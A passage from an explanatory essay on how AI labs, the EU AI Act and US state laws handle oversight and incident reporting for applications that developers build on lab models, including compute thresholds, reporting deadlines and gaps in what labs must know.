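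The labs can reply that their written terms are no weaker for developers. OpenAI's policies on protecting minors apply to developers too, and Anthropic asks them for extra measures such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. A reading app with fixed exercises and a teacher in the room may also be safer for a ten-year-old than a general chatbot. That is a good argument for letting developers serve children, but it does not answer the complaint about enforcement. A lab can test its own parental controls before launch, but it often learns from a consumer group's published report that a developer's controls are missing.

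Labs could narrow this gap without reviewing every application again. They could ask only developers of products for children, patients or other vulnerable people to submit test results, including results from long conversations, before launch. This would delay some useful products, and a dishonest developer could describe a toy as an office assistant. The check would still catch companies that had not thought about the problem.

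### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, from downstream providers, who build systems on those models. Since August 2025, model providers have had to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, and the types of system it can be integrated into. A lab can meet the last requirement by listing broad categories.

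Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, including two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

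A developer who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A third of GPT-4's training compute would cost about $17 million, based on the earlier estimate of $50 million for the total. Almost no one who fine-tunes a model through an API will come near the threshold, and a developer who only writes instructions does not modify the model.

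A developer can take on heavier duties much more easily by changing what a system is for. If the firm behind the vet clinic's text box adapts it to rank job applicants, the adapted system counts as high-risk, and the firm becomes responsible for it as the provider. But most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues were unsure whether regulators could require labs to keep the ability to restrict a model. The EU can now order a provider to restrict one under a procedure set out in law, which is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than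 the order it received from Washington was.

### Incident reports under US state law

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is aimed at disasters, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Reportable incidents are mostly harm from such a risk, dangerous loss of control over a model, and theft of its weights that leads to injury. The law does not require an independent audit, but large developers must publish how they use outside assessors.

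New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires labs to report similar incidents within 72 hours. Neither law would have required a report about AkiraBot's spam or the teddy bear's conversations.

Another California law, on companion chatbots, covers some of the harm that these laws leave out. From July 2027, the operator of such a chatbot must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. For a downstream application, the operator will usually be the developer, so the lab may never see the figures.

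### What the lab does not have to know

None of these laws requires a lab to keep a register of the applications on its API, examine each one before launch, or find out what happens to the people who use it. The EU's code of practice asks providers of the most powerful models to monitor them after release and make it easy for developers and users to report incidents, but it focuses on severe risks. Ordinary harm can therefore go unreported without anyone breaking a rule. If a tutoring app gives thousands of pupils bad advice about their exams, the developer may not notice, the pupils may not know which lab's model they used, and the lab isn't required to find out.
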